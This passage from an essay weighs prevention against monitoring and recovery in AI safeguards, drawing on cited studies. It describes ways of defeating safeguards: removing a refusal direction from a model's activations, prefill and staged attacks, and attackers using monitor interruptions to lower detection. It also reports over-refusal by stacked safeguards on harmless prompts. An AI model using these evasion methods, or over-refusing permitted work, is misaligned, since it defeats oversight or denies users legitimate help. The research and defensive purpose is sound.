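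In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model from 2023. One safeguard, a probe of the model's internal activity, blocked 89 of 100 openly harmful prompts. But Vicuna gave harmful answers to only 7% of those prompts with no safeguard, so most of the prompts the probe blocked would not have drawn harmful answers anyway.

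The researchers then used 800 prompts optimised by an automated search. Vicuna on its own gave harmful answers to about 74% of them. The probe blocked 30 of the 800, or less than 4%. A separate guard model blocked 786, so a monitor can still catch attacks that often succeed against the model. But a second kind of automated attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. A developer needs to measure d again whenever attackers change their methods.

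### Layers rarely multiply

Developers often justify adding a safety layer by multiplying failure rates. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this calculation depends on the layers failing independently. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

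For two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail on the same input is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Multiplication is correct only when ρ is zero.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlaps for safeguards that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that a safeguard should block. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. The second judge caught only 30 of the 59 actions that the first let through, so its d as a backup was 51%, although it caught 89.5% of all 560.

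The errors of a set of fixed rules and one judge were much closer to independent. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and the two layers together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted if their errors were independent. This is plausibly because rules that match patterns in the text make different mistakes from a model that interprets it. But the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection from a field they were not written for, so a layer can still be weak even if its errors are independent of the other layer's. No attacker was adapting to the safeguards in this test either.

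Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20%. But when Yang combined the rule layer with groups of three judges, the extra rules caught no dangerous action that the combination had missed without them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their safeguards as a complete system, leaving out the strong guard model. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard. Multiplying the attack success rates for the six separate safeguards would have predicted about 14%, but 47% of the harmful requests had defeated every safeguard separately. Much of this overlap in failures arose because some requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that staged attacks beat a layered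 pipeline in 71% of cases, although an earlier attack had never succeeded against it.

### The case for putting prevention first

Prevention matters most when harm is irreversible. If a model gives out instructions for a biological weapon, f is close to 1 and H could be many deaths. Expected value also doesn't account for the fact that a company can learn from a thousand small failures but may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

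Attackers who keep trying can learn from each interruption. An answer that stops midway reveals more than a refusal does, because it shows that the model would have answered and roughly where the monitor stepped in. If 2% of attempts get past the guardrail (p = 0.02) and the monitor detects 80% of those failures (d = 0.8), 0.4% of attempts lead to an undetected failure, and 200 independent attempts give a 55% chance of at least one. If the attacker uses what the interruptions reveal to bring d down to 0.4, that chance rises to 91%.

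Being able to recover from failures may also make developers less careful about preventing them. Bhatia and Neuman argue that when an agent can undo mistakes easily, its developer will be tempted to let it guess more and ask the user less. They compare this to risk compensation, the theory that drivers with seat belts and better brakes take more risks. The developer benefits from the smoother product, while others bear part of the harm when it fails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem across the industry, where companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

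Relaxing prevention can cancel the benefit of recovery. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.25, recovery removes 60% of the harm, so a developer could let p rise from 2% to 5% before expected harm returned to its level before recovery was added. But if the developer measured d on the wrong attacks and the true value is 0.4, expected harm at p = 5% would be 0.035H, which is 75% more than with the original prevention and no recovery.

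Bhatia and Neuman say that nobody has measured this effect in AI agents, and that researchers still debate it for drivers. At least one developer has loosened restrictions after adding safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had reduced serious mental health problems and had new tools, and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He added that the earlier restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many users who had no such problems. If that is right, some relaxation was reasonable, and whether OpenAI went too far depends on figures it hasn't published.

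Bhatia and Neuman's remedy is to keep recovery but permanently lower an agent's reputation score every time one of its actions has to be undone, even if the repair was complete. Aviation safety programmes similarly record near misses. For a chat service, the equivalent would be to report every failure that a monitor caught as a failure of prevention, so that a rising p stays visible.

Finally, external recovery doesn't work if users can remove it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's monitors, which makes d zero for those monitors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer then can't centrally observe how people use the model or withdraw it.

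This argument also counts against most forms of prevention. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that neither safety training nor classifiers nor usage policies give reliable assurance for open models. Retraining can often remove a model's refusals, and presumably its ability to correct itself. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the original training data is more robust. For open models, the case for prevention therefore mainly supports controlling what the model learns during its original training.

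### Refusals that survive partial failure

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, Oregon State University, February 2026) proposes a way to make refusal itself harder to break. An electric door lock is fail-open if it opens when the power fails and fail-closed if it stays shut. The paper shows that refusals in current models are fail-open.

They start from a direction r in the model's internal representations, estimated as the average for harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the average for harmless prompts. To test whether refusals depend on r, they remove it from each representation h:

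h′ = h − (h · r / |r|²) × r

In four open models, weakening the model's activity along a single direction raised the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Six existing jailbreaks also weakened activity along this direction, which suggests that one weak point explains much of their success.

The training method builds backup ways to refuse over ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that the model currently relies on for refusing, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. After training, removing all ten directions from one model raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% in the same test when each training round had removed only the latest direction.

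Across five models and the six jailbreaks, the average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Four other training methods lowered it to between 2.1% and 11.1%, and the difference between 1.6% and 2.1% could be due to chance. The fail-closed models also answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other methods and about 95% for the original models. On these attacks, prevention reduced p by about 94%, more than recovery does in either row of the first table.

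But better refusals did not reliably produce better recovery. When Coalson and Hong prefilled the first few words of a harmful answer, the models continued it harmfully 21.7% of the time, down from 49.6%. The fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B had the lowest attack success rate of the five, at 0.5%, but it continued more than 83% of these answers. Attackers who could try 7,200 random variations of each prompt succeeded on 14% of prompts with one fail-closed model and 12% with another. The main tests covered models with 2 to 14 billion parameters that don't reason before answering, and an automated judge scored the answers.

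### What prevention leaves undone

The best commercial safeguards are much stronger than those of small open models, but they still fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Even $14,000 is within the budget of up to $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow in their definition of a novice attacker.

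The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. But it also says that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that this was still true of leading models, including Claude and Gemini.

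Tightening prevention further also burdens harmless users, as Fable 5's stricter classifiers did. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their complete system of seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8, and the complete system refused 83. These included 23 that no safeguard had rejected on its own, because some safeguards changed the text or instructions that the rest of the system used. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the complete system refused 398. In return, it let through 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone.

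A developer can compare the two kinds of measure by how much harm each averts per harmless user it disturbs. Let C be the harm done by one needless refusal or interruption, and suppose there are 10,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The numbers below are invented, with p = 0.02 and d = 0.8 as before. Stricter refusals halve p but turn away another 0.5% of harmless users, while a monitor wrongly interrupts 0.1%.

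| Measure | Harm averted per dangerous conversation | Harmless conversations disturbed | Worthwhile if H is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter refusals | 0.01H | 50 | 5,000C |
| Monitor, slow harm (f = 0.25) | 0.012H | 10 | 833C |
| Monitor, fast harm (f = 0.95) | 0.0008H | 10 | 12,500C |

The same monitor is the best of these measures against slow harm and the worst against fast harm. With these numbers, it averts more harm per disturbed user than stricter refusals whenever d(1 − f) exceeds 0.1. For slow harm, it would still meet that condition if d were 0.3 instead of 0.8. For biological weapons, H would exceed all three thresholds, so a developer that can implement both measures should do so. The choice is harder for moderate dangers such as the padlock instructions, where H may be a few hundred or a few thousand times the harm of spoiling a novelist's scene.
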